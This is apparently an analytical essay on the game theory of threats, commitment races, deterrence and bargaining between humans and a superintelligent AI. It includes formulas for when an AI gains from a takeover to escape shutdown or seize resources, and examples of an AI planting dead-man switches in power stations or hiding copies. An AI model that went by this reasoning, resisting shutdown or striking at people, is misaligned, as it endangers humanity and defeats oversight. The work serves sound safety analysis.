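If all three claims are true, a rational AI cannot intend a useless punishment, however much it would gain from the intention. Kavka proposes that the agent get around this by changing itself. He compares it to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a good college hoping to pick up the other students' habits. Kroon disputes the third claim and argues that a fully rational agent can form and keep such an intention.

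The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier attacked the second claim in 1984. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) sets out Gauthier's argument as follows. Forming the intention to retaliate serves the agent's aims, so it is rational. Nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, so retaliating must be rational too, even though it does the agent no good at the time. Gauthier supported this with a different account of rational choice, in which an agent chooses the disposition that will serve it best overall and then acts on it, without asking at each moment which act would do it the most good.

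MacIntosh thinks the first version sounds like arguing that something must be true because it would be useful if it were. The version based on dispositions is harder to dismiss, but the philosopher Mark Vorobej found a weakness in it. A disposition to retaliate is best only until an attack happens, so an agent that picks the best disposition should then switch to not retaliating. An enemy can predict this and will not be deterred. Gauthier could reply that the agent already allowed for the risk of failure when it made its choice, and that recalculating counts that risk twice. MacIntosh answers that the circumstances have changed, because the agent accepted a risk of retaliating in exchange for a chance of deterring the attack, and that chance is now gone.

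Lewis agreed with Gauthier that forming an intention to retaliate could be rational, but denied that this made retaliation rational. He judged forming the intention and acting on it separately, so he thought a person could rationally commit to doing something that would be irrational to carry out.

Gauthier later withdrew much of his defence. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he proposed that carrying out a threat is rational only if the agent still does better than if it had never adopted a policy of threatening. Suppose such a policy is worth 100 units to the AI over its lifetime. If the AI would lose 20 units by punishing a company, it would still be 80 ahead, so it should punish. If it would lose 300 in a war with humanity, it would end up 200 behind, so it should not fight, and people who understood its reasoning would not believe the threat. Gauthier called the second kind of threat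 apocalyptic because carrying it out would be utterly disastrous for the agent, and he concluded that no rational agent could sincerely make one. Whether a war with humanity would be apocalyptic for the AI depends on how much the AI would lose even if it won.

MacIntosh suggests that an agent could also make retaliation rational by changing what it wants. If an agent would do better by wanting revenge, it has a reason to acquire that desire, and taking revenge would then satisfy the desire. Lewis had earlier considered a similar move, but thought that a desire that clashes with all the agent's others makes revenge rational only in a minimal sense. People can seldom choose their desires, but an AI might be able to change its own by retraining itself.

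Lewis also thought real nuclear deterrence avoided the puzzle. A president whose country had just been attacked would not know how much was left, or whether a counterattack might destroy missiles the enemy had not yet fired. Nobody could be sure that retaliation would be useless, and Lewis thought this uncertainty was enough to frighten any enemy. An AI that had just survived an attack could be equally unsure whether the attackers had a second weapon or a hidden rival. Greater uncertainty would give it more reason to disable everyone involved, which makes the threat more credible but also makes the AI more dangerous to bystanders.

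The company needs to know what the AI will do, but it doesn't need to settle what rationality requires. Brams and Kilgour, who applied game theory to the superpowers, made a related objection to Gauthier's 1984 argument. They thought his reasoning made sense only if a prior commitment guaranteed that the threat would be carried out.

### Punishment by machine

Such a guarantee could come from handing the decision to someone or something else. Kavka notes that theorists of conflict had considered using people known to be eager for revenge or machines programmed to retaliate automatically.

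The American strategist Herman Kahn took the second idea to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). His imaginary doomsday machine was a computer connected to sensors and to enough nuclear bombs to destroy all human life. If the sensors detected a forbidden act, such as the explosion of several nuclear weapons over the United States, the computer would set off the bombs and nobody could stop it. This removes the second move of the threat game, because no one chooses between punishing the act and letting it pass. Kahn thought the machine would be frightening and hard to evade, but he did not recommend building one because it was not controllable enough, since a single failure could kill everyone.

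An AI could place a simple program in a city's power stations that would shut them down if anyone attacked a certain data centre, and then give up its own access to the program. MacIntosh discusses dispositions of this kind, which work like a dead man's switch and cause behaviour whatever the agent wants by then. He observes that building a machine can be rational even if the machine itself is not. But the AI could no longer hold back if the attack was an accident, and for the threat to work, people would have to believe that it had really given up control.

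### Programs that read each other

A doomsday machine responds to what its enemy does, but a program could also respond to what its enemy has committed to doing. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). In the games he describes, each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move.

Suppose an AI and a government that lets software decide for it must each choose, once, whether to keep a truce or raid the other's data centres. If both keep the truce, each gets 3 units. If both raid, each gets 1. If only one raids, the raider gets 5 and the victim gets 0. This game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by raiding whatever the other does, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other keeps the truce and 1 instead of 0 if the other raids. Two players who simply chose their moves would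 therefore both raid, even though both would be better off if both kept the truce.

Suppose each side submits this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, keep the truce. Otherwise, raid." The programs match, so the truce holds and each side gets 3. If the government submits anything else, the AI's program raids, and the government can get at most 1. The AI is in the same position, so neither side gains by changing its program. The truce holds even though the sides meet only once and neither has a reputation to protect.

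Cooperation is only one of the possible results. If one side submits a program that always raids, the other can do no better than raid as well, so mutual raiding is still an equilibrium. A truce can also be unfair. The AI's program could raid 60 per cent of the time against a government program that always kept the truce with it, giving the AI an average of 4.2 units and the government 1.2. If each program also raided whenever the other was not the agreed one, the government would still accept this, because refusing would leave it with at most 1. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet, 2010) proves that, in two-player games, suitable conditional commitments can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself. Humans could therefore end up with a stable peace that was barely better for them than conflict.

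The matching test is also fragile, because one extra space in the code would end the truce. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a post revised in 2026, describes programs that reason about each other instead. One of them demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually give in, and otherwise insists on at least half.

### What an AI could show about itself

An AI has some advantages over a nuclear power in making threats credible. It may be able to rewrite the part of itself that decides whether to punish. It may also be able to punish with little loss to itself, for example by locking a company out of its own computers, and it would then need little commitment to follow through. But an AI that can rewrite itself can usually do so again, and once its line had been crossed, it would have the reason Vorobej identified for going back. The rewrite binds the AI only if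 it also removes the AI's ability or wish to reverse it.

People would then have to know about the change. In the running case, they could not read the AI's policy in its code, as the two programs do. Much of the behaviour of current AI systems comes from billions of numbers set in training, which nobody can read as a list of rules. The AI could publish a short program and claim that it controlled the rest of the system, but people would have to understand the rest of the system to check this. An AI that feared attack might also refuse a full inspection, because an inspector who could confirm its policy might also find its weaknesses.

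Even a small chance that people misread an AI's plan may weaken its threat. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, revisit the chain store game and let some defenders commit to a plan at the start. If there is a slight chance that challengers misread the plan, the threat no longer deters any of them, so they all enter and no defender fights.

This happens because the challengers already have a firm prediction of what a committed defender would choose. If they observe a different plan, they assume they have misread it. The defender therefore cannot change the challengers' behaviour by choosing a different plan, so it has no reason to choose one that involves fighting. Adolph and Wolfstetter exclude plans that involve chance, and they note that in a simpler game, allowing such plans can restore the value of commitment. Their result also depends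 on challengers trusting their theory so completely that they dismiss clear evidence against it. Real companies might take a published policy more seriously, especially after seeing the AI follow it. Still, the result counts against assuming that an AI could make people believe a threat just by binding itself to carry it out.

Better tools for interpreting AI systems would help, and *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists them among the ways AIs might verify each other's commitments. But these tools would not let an AI verify human commitments. A president cannot show an AI the code that will determine her decisions, and her successor may decide differently. Governments could offer partial substitutes, such as published laws or automatic systems that the AI could inspect. For most human decisions, though, the AI would have to respond to what people did, because it could not check in advance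 what they would do.

### Racing to commit

A side that binds itself first leaves the other to respond to a commitment already made, but both may try this at once. In a passage that Baliga and Sjöström quote, Schelling illustrated the danger with two people haggling by letter. Each letter states a final price and binds its writer once signed, but the other person learns of it only when it arrives. If both sign before either letter arrives, they may be bound to incompatible prices, in which case there is no sale. People who study conflict between AIs call this a commitment race.

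Baliga and Sjöström review a model in which each side can try to bind itself to a demand, and each attempt succeeds with probability q. If only one side succeeds, the other gives way. If both succeed, they fight a war neither intended. When trying has little downside, both sides try, so the chance of war is q². That is 25 per cent if q is 0.5 and 81 per cent if q is 0.9, so better methods of commitment make war more likely. In one version of the model, making war more destructive also makes it more likely. A side that has failed to commit will concede more to avoid a more destructive war, so both sides have more to gain from trying to commit.

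In the running case, an AI might bind itself to punish any company that built a rival, while governments passed laws requiring automatic sabotage of the AI's data centres if it punished anyone. Each side might see its own measure as sensible deterrence, but together the measures would lead to war if a single company built a rival. Humans would probably be slower to commit, since legislatures take months to act, which gives the AI another reason to announce its terms early. People might respond by binding themselves never to give in to extortion, which could also conflict with the AI's commitment.

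*A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes a race of this kind between two AIs, Alice and Bob. They can commit in stages before they bargain, for instance by first adopting a general rule for making decisions and fixing their exact demands later. Each can also choose whether to find out what the other has committed to. If Bob expects Alice to learn of an aggressive demand and adjust to it, he has a reason to make one, so she may choose not to find out until she is ready to commit herself. Bob can do the same, and Alice may then end up insisting on 50 per cent and Bob on 70.

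The post allows that each side may be wrong about what the other will do, so it does not assume that they will settle into an equilibrium. But it assumes that every commitment is fully believable and that only two parties are involved, so reputation plays no part. Neither assumption would be safe between humans and an AI. If people doubted the AI's commitments, they might be slower to give way to it, and also slower to notice that it could no longer back down.

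Clashing commitments do less harm if they are not all-or-nothing. A reader of the post suggests a rule for two parties that each insist on 51 per cent of some resource. If each takes 50 per cent, each destroys a little of the other's share because the other took too much, and a little more because it got too little itself. The losses stop when both have 47 per cent. Each loses 3 points by being stubborn, but they might have lost everything if they had committed to fight over the missing point.

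## Whether the AI would gain more by striking first

An AI that wants humans to stop endangering it can threaten to retaliate against anyone who crosses its red line, or it can strike first and leave nobody able to cross it. A first strike has to succeed only once, while a threat has to keep deterring humans for as long as the two sides live together. In the running example, a first strike would succeed, so the AI has a reason to keep the peace only if it would gain more from peace than from a war it is sure to win.

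### The danger of being switched off

Saklakov turns this choice into a calculation. Time passes in steps, and the AI earns a reward r for each step it is running. It discounts later rewards by a factor γ. In each step, humans switch it off for good with probability p. The AI can end this danger by taking over, but doing so brings a one-time loss C, which covers the resources it uses up and the damage it suffers.

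If the AI keeps the peace, it has a probability of (1 − p)^t of still running after t steps, and a reward that far off is worth γ^t × r today. Adding up all future steps gives the value of peace:

r / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

If the AI takes over at once, it pays C instead of earning a reward in the first step. After that it earns r in every step and nobody can switch it off. Takeover is therefore worth

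−C + γr / (1 − γ).

Suppose r is 1 and γ is 0.99, so takeover is worth 99 − C. Saklakov works out the first row of the table below, and the other two follow from the same formulas.

| Chance of shutdown per step | Value of peace | Takeover pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.3 | 48.8 |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.01% | 99.0 | about 0 |

With a 1 per cent chance of shutdown, the AI would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to remove the danger. If the chance were 0.01 per cent, it would not take over even if it lost only one step's reward by doing so, because removing so small a danger would gain it less than that.

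A threat that restrains humans therefore also removes this motive for striking them. In the earlier example, 100 groups each have a 0.1 per cent chance of crossing the red line in any year, so there is one crossing every ten years on average. If one crossing in a hundred destroyed the AI, p would be 0.1 per cent a year, and the AI would gain from any takeover in which it lost less than eight years' reward. If deterrence made crossings ten times rarer, p would fall to 0.01 per cent and the AI would gain nothing from a takeover. Hidden spare copies would have the same effect because fewer attacks would succeed, so in this respect an AI is safer to live with if it is hard to destroy.

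The more patient the AI is, the smaller p, the risk of shutdown at each step, has to be to keep it from striking first. Saklakov shows that an AI that could take over without losses would do so if its discount factor were above (1 − √p) / (1 − p), which is about 0.91 when p is 1 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.999, it would do so unless p were below about one in a million. Even if p were 0.01 per cent, this more patient AI would give up as much as 90 steps' reward to take over. A superintelligence that planned for the next ten thousand years might well be this patient. Deterring it would then require either that humans were almost certain not to shut it down or that war would cause it heavy losses.

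Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which fits the running case, but a small chance of failure would make a large difference. Suppose the AI wins with probability s and loses everything otherwise. If winning involves no losses, attempting a takeover is worth 99 × s. With p at 0.1 per cent, peace is worth 91, so the AI gains by attacking only if its chance of winning is above about 92 per cent. Saklakov also assumes that the losses from a takeover never change, so the AI attacks at once or not at all. An AI that expected those losses to fall could have a reason to wait, and its good behaviour in the meantime would be weak evidence of its plans.

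His theorem that peace requires an AI with something to lose by fighting depends on these calculations. But he keeps p the same whether or not humans decide to trust the AI. If trust meant that nobody ever tried to switch it off, p would be zero. Peace would then be worth 100 in the example and takeover at most 99, so the AI would prefer peace however patient or impatient it was. Under the theorem, the prospects for peace are therefore worst when humans remain dangerous even after deciding to trust the AI. That is realistic when there are many human groups, since governments could trust the AI while a sect or a rival company kept trying to destroy it.

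### What the AI could seize

In Saklakov's model the AI earns the same reward after a takeover as before it. A real takeover would also give it land, power stations and chip factories. To include these, let g be the extra reward the AI earns in every step after it has seized them. Takeover is then worth

−C + γ(r + g) / (1 − γ).

Suppose humans are perfectly obedient, so that p is zero and peace is worth 100. If seized resources would raise the AI's reward by 10 per cent, takeover is worth 108.9 − C, and the AI gains by attacking if it loses less than 8.9 in the war. If the resources would double its reward, it gains by attacking if it loses less than 98. If the war caused it no losses, an increase of just over 1 per cent would be enough to make takeover worthwhile. The AI could therefore still attack obedient humans for their resources, although it would have to subtract from g whatever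 those humans had been producing for it.

People disagree about how large g would be. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that an AI truly indifferent to people would find a better use for the things that keep them alive. It could burn living matter for energy, and if it enclosed the Sun to collect sunlight, the Earth would freeze. There is far more energy elsewhere, but Soares thinks this would not protect people, because the AI can take both. It would only need to get more energy from the Earth than it used to collect that energy.

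One critic in the discussion below the post asks for numbers and guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. He also guesses that keeping the Earth habitable might delay the AI's expansion by about a month. If he is right, g is practically zero and the AI has no reason to attack obedient people for their resources.

He argues that with so little at stake, even a faint preference for or against human survival would decide what the AI did. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people willingly spend far more on the environment and on many other things they care about only slightly. Soares replies that the post concerns an AI with no such preference, and he thinks that making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He compares people to horses, whose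 numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car, and which are still around only because some people like having them.

The critic's estimate depends on the AI being able to reach the resources of space. If all its data centres were on Earth, humans might own most of the electricity and chips it could use, and g could then be large for years or decades. The critic also thinks small gains would matter a great deal if the AI were fighting other AIs. It might then seize human resources because a lead of a few days could win it a much larger share of everything. He considers this the most likely reason humanity would die out after a takeover.

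### The risk of a rival superintelligence

Soares also argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which could have a chance against the first even if humanity had none. He thinks the first AI would find it easier to kill everyone than to monitor every human project or protect everything it built from a rival that did not yet exist.

In Saklakov's terms, p now includes the chance that a rival built by humans destroys the AI. Monitoring could lower this chance, but it would also reduce the AI's reward at every step. Suppose monitoring removed the danger completely but took 10 per cent of the AI's reward. The value of peace would fall from 100 to 90, and the AI would gain from any takeover that involved losses of less than 9. If monitoring took only 1 per cent, peace would be worth 99, and even a takeover without losses would be no better.

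Soares's critics expect that monitoring humans would take few resources. One of them thinks that several superintelligent AI police officers for every living person would use little energy compared with what human bodies already use. Another suggests that the AI could destroy human technology and leave the people alive, because eight billion people without computers or factories could not build a rival soon. A third doubts that a human-built rival would be much of a threat, because a superintelligence would be far better than humans at designing its own successors, and a successor that did not share its goals would be a greater danger to it. Someone replies that the AI could face both threats at once.

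These are arguments against extermination, but some of them describe outcomes that are not peaceful. People with several police officers each would not be running their own affairs, and destroying the world's technology would itself be a first strike, killing the many people who depend on global supply chains. The critics' probabilities also assume a takeover. The critic who estimated g puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people nearer to 50 per cent than to 99. Another gives very rough odds, later revised, of 40 per cent that it would kill more than half of humanity and 20 per cent that it would kill more than 99 per cent. They disagree with Soares about what a first strike would do to people, but this does not settle how likely the AI is to make one.

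A more hopeful argument comes from biology, where powerful species seldom set out to exterminate weaker ones. Sometimes both benefit from living together. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among them, although the wolves could easily eat their young. Zoologists think the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves catch rodents more easily near the monkeys. In other cases the stronger species avoids the weaker one, as swimmers avoid jellyfish, or ignores it, as most people ignore plankton. On this argument, greater ability need not change the pattern, because it makes cooperation and avoidance easier as well as killing.

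This argument gives every species equal weight, though most species have nothing that people want. Those that lived on land people wanted have done worse, and humans have wiped out many rainforest species without meaning them any harm. The relationships we see today are also only the ones that lasted. Soares thinks people would endanger an AI because they could build something capable of defeating it, and jellyfish pose no such danger to humanity. The biological cases therefore show that coexistence is possible despite great differences in power, but they are weak evidence of how often it would occur between humans and an AI.

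### A game in which attacking always pays

So far only the AI has been making a choice. Salib and Goldstein model a conflict in which humans and AIs each choose without knowing what the other side will do. Each side can attack, which means trying to permanently disempower the other, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
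| **Humans ignore the AI** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one over raiding data centres. By attacking, the AI gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if humans ignore it, and 1,000 instead of nothing if they attack. The same holds for humans, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each.

The assumptions behind the order of the numbers matter more than their exact values. A successful attacker gains the resources that the other side would have used, though the war destroys some of them. Attacking is better than waiting to be attacked, and a war in which both sides attack destroys more than a one-sided one. Salib and Goldstein assume that neither side would settle for a limited attack. An AI that killed only the executive who tried to shut it down could expect reprisals from a much larger group of people.

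The paper then considers whether a promise not to harm the AI could prevent the war. Suppose the law forbids humans to delete the AI or change its goals, but lets them force it to work for them. Humans now choose between exploiting the AI and ignoring it, and the AI chooses between obeying and attacking. An exploited AI will obey only if it gets more than the 1,000 units it would get by fighting. Humans will exploit it only if they keep more than the 3,000 they would get by ignoring it. There are 5,000 units to divide, so both conditions can hold, for example if the AI gets 1,500 and humans keep 3,500.

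If the lone attacker's payoff falls from 5,000 to 3,999, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because 3,999 is more than 3,000. But this modest change in what war destroys rules out every version of the promise that could have worked, because giving the AI 1,000 would leave humans with 2,999, which is less than they would get by ignoring the AI. The promise is also hard to believe, because every unit it gives the AI comes from humans, who would gain by breaking it later.

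In the running case, the AI makes the promise. With the same numbers, it could take 3,500 and leave humans 1,500, which they would accept because fighting would get them only 1,000. In Salib and Goldstein's version, the law has already removed humans' option to attack, but nobody can remove that option from an AI strong enough to defeat humanity. If people obeyed, the AI could still attack and get 5,000 instead of 3,500, and its promise would give it no reason to accept the smaller amount.

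The model's equal payoffs are also a poor fit for an AI that is sure to win, since Salib and Goldstein designed it for AIs that might lose. Such an AI would get about the same from a war whether or not humans attacked first, so its choice would depend mainly on whether a war would leave it with more than it has in peace.

### Fear of surprise attack

Salib and Goldstein note that other games might describe the conflict better, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. If war destroyed so much that a lone attacker got only 2,500, and the other payoffs stayed the same, the conflict would be an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which both peace and war are equilibria.

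Peace then depends on how much each side suspects the other. If the AI thinks there is a probability x that humans will attack, ignoring them is worth 3,000 × (1 − x) to it on average, and attacking is worth 1,000 × x + 2,500 × (1 − x). Attacking is better once x is above one third, even though the AI would prefer peace to the most successful war. Peace can survive more suspicion when a successful attack is worth less compared with peace. If a lone attack brought only 1,000, for example, attacking would be better only once x was above two thirds.

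Schelling called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. His example is a householder who goes downstairs with a gun at night and finds an armed burglar. The burglar might prefer to leave quietly, and the householder might prefer to let him. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same thing.

Preparations for defence can make this fear worse. Political scientists call it a security dilemma when the steps one side takes to protect itself make the other less safe. Robert Jervis, whom Salib and Goldstein cite, argued in 1978 that the danger is greatest when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. An AI that copied itself into hidden data centres might only want to survive an attack, but it would also need those copies to start one. Humans who built a worldwide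 emergency switch for AI systems might intend to use it only if the AI attacked, but the AI would have no way of knowing that.

In the running case, the two sides would not be equally afraid. Humans who expected an attack would have little to lose by trying to shut the AI down, however poor their chances. The AI would not be afraid of losing a war, but it might still fear that a single attempt to destroy it would succeed. Suppose it learns that humans are about to make one attempt that has a 10 per cent chance of destroying it, after which it will be safe forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting is worth 90.1 and taking over is worth 99 − C, where C is what the AI loses in the takeover, so it gains by striking if C is less than 8.9. This single threat gives it slightly more reason to attack than a permanent 0.1 per cent danger in every step would.

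Humans would have to know the AI's motives to stay calm, but Saklakov argues that they may be unable to find out. Calculating whether a complex system would gain from a takeover may take more computing power than anyone has. He concludes that people might attack even an AI that had no wish to fight them, because they could not be sure of its intentions.

In the game of chicken, mutual attack is the worst outcome for each side. Suppose it leaves both with nothing, a side that gives way keeps 1,000, and a lone attacker again gets 5,000. Each side now wants to attack if it expects the other to give way, and to give way if it expects an attack. Peace at 3,000 each is no longer an equilibrium, because either side could get more by attacking if the other would give way. One side would probably dominate the other. Humans would be the ones to give way, since they would lose a war and the AI would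 not.

Whether threats help depends on which game the two sides are playing. In chicken, a side that visibly prepares to fight back makes an attack on it less attractive. In an assurance game, the same preparations make the other side more suspicious and may cause the attack they were meant to prevent. An AI and a government could also disagree about which game they were in. A government that thought it was deterring an aggressive AI might be alarming one that only wanted to be left alone.

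### Why repetition does not protect the weaker side

People often cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they expect to meet again. Suppose humans and the AI play Salib and Goldstein's game in every period, and each follows a simple rule: ignore the other side until it attacks, and then attack it in every period from then on. Peace brings 3,000 per period. A side that breaks it gets 5,000 once and 1,000 in every later period. With a discount factor δ, keeping the peace is at least as good if

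3,000 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5,000 + 1,000 × δ / (1 − δ).

This simplifies to δ ≥ (5,000 − 3,000) / (5,000 − 1,000), or 0.5. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 would get 30,000 from peace and 14,000 from breaking it. Almost any AI patient enough to make long-term plans would meet this condition.

The calculation assumes that the victim is still there to punish the attacker. Salib and Goldstein point out that an attack in their game is final, so the game cannot be played again. Suppose that humans have a probability v of surviving an attack with enough strength to hold the AI to 1,000 per period. If they do not survive, the AI keeps its 5,000 in every period. The condition for peace then becomes

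δ × v ≥ 0.5.

The AI gains by attacking, however patient it is, if humans have less than a 50 per cent chance of surviving in a condition to punish it. With a discount factor of 0.9, humans would need about a 56 per cent chance to deter it. In the running case that chance, v, is close to zero, so the AI has no reason to hold back for the sake of future dealings unless peace itself is worth more to it than what it could seize.

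Nuclear powers deter a first strike by hiding missiles in submarines, so that a country which has been destroyed can still destroy its attacker. Humans would need something similar that an AI could not find or disable. Repeated dealings do more to deter smaller offences. If the AI punished a company more harshly than it had promised, people would survive to distrust it, and that would hurt it in later dealings.

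Someone else might punish the AI on humanity's behalf. Saklakov mentions that humans could try to play several AIs off against one another, but he also suggests that one AI might attack humans early to get ahead of another. He conjectures that a single AI with something to gain from a takeover could drag all the others into conflict. A participant in the discussion of Soares's post thinks competing AIs would probably cooperate to disempower humans, and compares them to the colonial powers, which fought one another constantly while taking over other people's land.

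### Strong enough to punish, strong enough to attack

An AI's threat to retaliate is more believable if it can punish people easily. But the same abilities also make conquest easier. An AI that can lock any company out of its computers within minutes could probably do the same to an army. One that can run power stations without human staff can punish a city without harming itself, but it also needs the city less. According to Salib and Goldstein, an arbitrarily powerful AI could attack while losing and risking very little.

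For an AI below that extreme, there may be a range in which both halves of the arrangement work. Suppose the AI loses 0.2 steps' worth of reward by punishing one company and 20 steps' worth by taking over. With γ at 0.99, p at 0.1 per cent and nothing to gain from seizing human property, it attacks only if the loss from a takeover is below 8, so it does not attack. If it then becomes so much stronger that both losses fall to a tenth, the smaller loss from punishing a company hardly matters, because people already believed the AI would punish at a loss of 0.2. But the loss from a takeover is now only 2, so the AI gains by attacking.

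Greater strength might also make people more obedient and the AI harder to kill. If that lowered p to 0.01 per cent, the AI would have no reason to attack even at a cost of 2. An AI that wanted only to be safe could therefore grow stronger without becoming more likely to strike, as long as human attacks became rarer or less effective quickly enough.

That reasoning fails if the AI wants what people have. If taking people's resources would raise its reward by 10 per cent and p is 0.01 per cent, the AI gains by attacking when a takeover costs less than about 9.9. It would not attack at a cost of 20, but it would at a cost of 2, even though people have become more obedient in the meantime. Such an AI would be deterred only if war cost it more or people were worth more to it alive.

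## What humans could withhold, and what peace it would buy

Humans can bargain with the AI in two ways: by threatening to destroy what it would otherwise seize, and by offering to keep producing things it wants. The peace they could get depends on how much each matters to the AI.

### How much there is to bargain over

Salib and Goldstein give an example in which humans and AIs compete for a fixed stock of resources. A war would destroy 20 per cent of the stock, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, so each expects 40 per cent from fighting. Any peaceful division that gives both sides more than 40 per cent is better for both than war, so humans could end up with anything between 40 and 60 per cent. This bargaining range is as wide as the share that war would destroy.

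The range still exists when one side is much stronger, but it shifts in that side's favour. Suppose the AI would win 99 per cent of the time and war would destroy 1 per cent of the resources. The AI expects 0.99 × 99, or about 98 per cent, from fighting, and humans expect just under 1 per cent. Both sides would still prefer some deals to war, but the AI would do better by fighting than by accepting a deal that gives humans more than about 2 per cent.

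| AI's chance of winning | Share destroyed by war | Human share in a peaceful deal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% to 60% |
| 99% | 20% | 0.8% to 20.8% |
| 99% | 1% | 1% to 2% |
| 100% | 1% | 0% to 1% |

If an AI is certain to win a war against humans, the most that humans can get from a peace deal is as much as the war would destroy. They may get much less, because an AI that can commit to a final offer only has to leave humans slightly better off than war would.

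Even a small share of a much larger economy could be a lot for humans. If the AI's inventions multiplied world output by a hundred, 1 per cent of it would equal all of today's output. But people would have to survive on their share from the first year, before any of that growth had happened.

### Four reasons not to steal everything

Salib and Goldstein's example leaves out production. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (June 2026 version), the economist Henry Thompson asks what would stop a misaligned AI from taking whatever people make. He imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make as many paperclips as possible, so it needs zinc, which humans own. Thompson weakens the human position step by step through four cases. He ranks the payoffs without giving numbers, so the numbers below are illustrations that fit his rankings.

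In the first case, a government can punish the AI. Stealing the zinc is worth 10 to the AI and buying it is worth 4, but a punished theft is worth −5. People gain 5 from selling the zinc and lose 8 if the AI steals it without being punished. If punishing the theft would bring their total loss to 3, they will punish it, so the AI buys. If punishing it would bring their total loss to 9, they will tolerate the theft, so the AI steals. This case does not apply to the running example, where the AI is too strong for any government to punish.

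The second case has several equally strong AIs, each with its own territory. No government can punish them, but people can move some of their production from one territory to another. An AI that steals everything gets 10 now and only 2 in each later period, because people move production to a rival that steals less. If it instead skims, it takes 6 every period and leaves people enough that they stay. The AI skims if its discount factor is at least 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, skimming is worth 60 and stealing everything is worth 28. With a discount factor of 0.3, stealing everything is worth more, at 10.9 against 8.6.

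In the third case, people have no other AI to turn to, because there is only one or because the AIs work together. The AI still has a reason for restraint, because people who have lost everything have little reason to mine more zinc. The AI's income again falls from 10 to 2 after a theft, so a patient AI taxes people instead, which gives the same payoffs as skimming. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting claim on his subjects' output has an "encompassing interest" in their prosperity. Such an AI might also limit its own power. If people produce 100 units under a 60 per cent tax but would produce 200 if they could rely on a 40 per cent limit, the limit raises the AI's income from 60 to 80.

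The AI in the fourth case has only one chance to take anything, so it has no lasting interest in human output. Thompson bases this case on a study of trade with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. People move first, and they produce only enough to live on because the AI would steal any surplus. Stealing what little they have is worth 2 to the AI and ignoring them is worth 5, while a full supply of zinc would be worth 8. The AI can get that supply only by paying in advance for zinc that people have not yet produced. If it discounts the delivery by a factor of 0.9, the deal is worth 7.2 to it, so it pays. If the factor is 0.5, the deal is worth 4, and the AI ignores people instead.

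| Case | People's payoff if the restraint works | People's payoff if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Government sanctions | 5 | −8 |
| Rival AIs | −2 every period | −8 once, then −3 every period |
| One AI with a lasting interest | −2 every period | −8 every period |
| Payment in advance | 5 | 1, from living at subsistence |

Thompson writes that human welfare gets worse from case to case, but this is true only of the first three. In the last case, people who deal with a patient AI get their best possible payoff. The improvement comes from a change in the assumptions. Trade is the AI's least profitable option in the two middle cases, while in the last case only stealing a surplus is more profitable than trade.

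Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people cannot punish the AI, they have no exit, and the AI is impatient. The first two hold in the running case, so whether the worst outcome occurs depends on the AI's patience. He expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

Payment in advance also depends on two assumptions in the model. The AI must be unable or unwilling to take its payment back, which is more plausible for a vaccine that people have already used than for gold. It must also be unable to force people to work. Thompson considers slavery when discussing the third case, and argues that a patient slave-owner would provide food, healthcare and education if that raised output. But this gives the AI no reason to look after people who are too old or too ill to produce anything.

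### Contracts with an AI

Salib and Goldstein also rely on trade, but they want to secure it by law. They would give AIs the right to make enforceable contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as companies already can.

Contracts matter because an ordinary sale can be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a seller values goods at 1, a buyer values them at 6, and they agree on a price of 3. If both keep the agreement, each ends up with about 3. But a buyer who takes the goods without paying does better still, and so does a seller who takes the money and keeps the goods. If each expects to be cheated, they never trade, and each is left with 1. A court that makes cheats pay damages removes the incentive to cheat.

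The other two rights protect the first. Without property rights, the AI's owner could confiscate whatever it earned. Without the right to sue, people could threaten to destroy the AI unless it agreed to their terms. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which took the wealth of merchants of Jewish descent by threatening them with prosecution. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with Portuguese ones because they could not recover debts from someone in the Inquisition's prisons.

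No court could enforce a contract in which humans and AIs promised not to attack each other, because no court would be left to hear the case after a successful attack. Legal rights for AIs are supposed to work indirectly, by making peace more profitable than war. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side earns 3 units from every deal, and attacking brings at most 5,000. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more from peace than it could have from an attack.

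That calculation ignores discounting. They say that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed, but that holds only if the discounting is very slight. If the AI valued each deal 1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series would be worth 3 / (1 − 0.99), or 300 units, and the AI would attack. Peace is worth more to the AI than attacking only if the discount factor from one deal to the next is above 0.9994. An AI that made a thousand deals a day could easily meet that condition, because it would pass 5,000 units within two days. The argument therefore works only if trade is large and fast compared with what the AI could seize, and it is not enough for each deal to benefit both sides.

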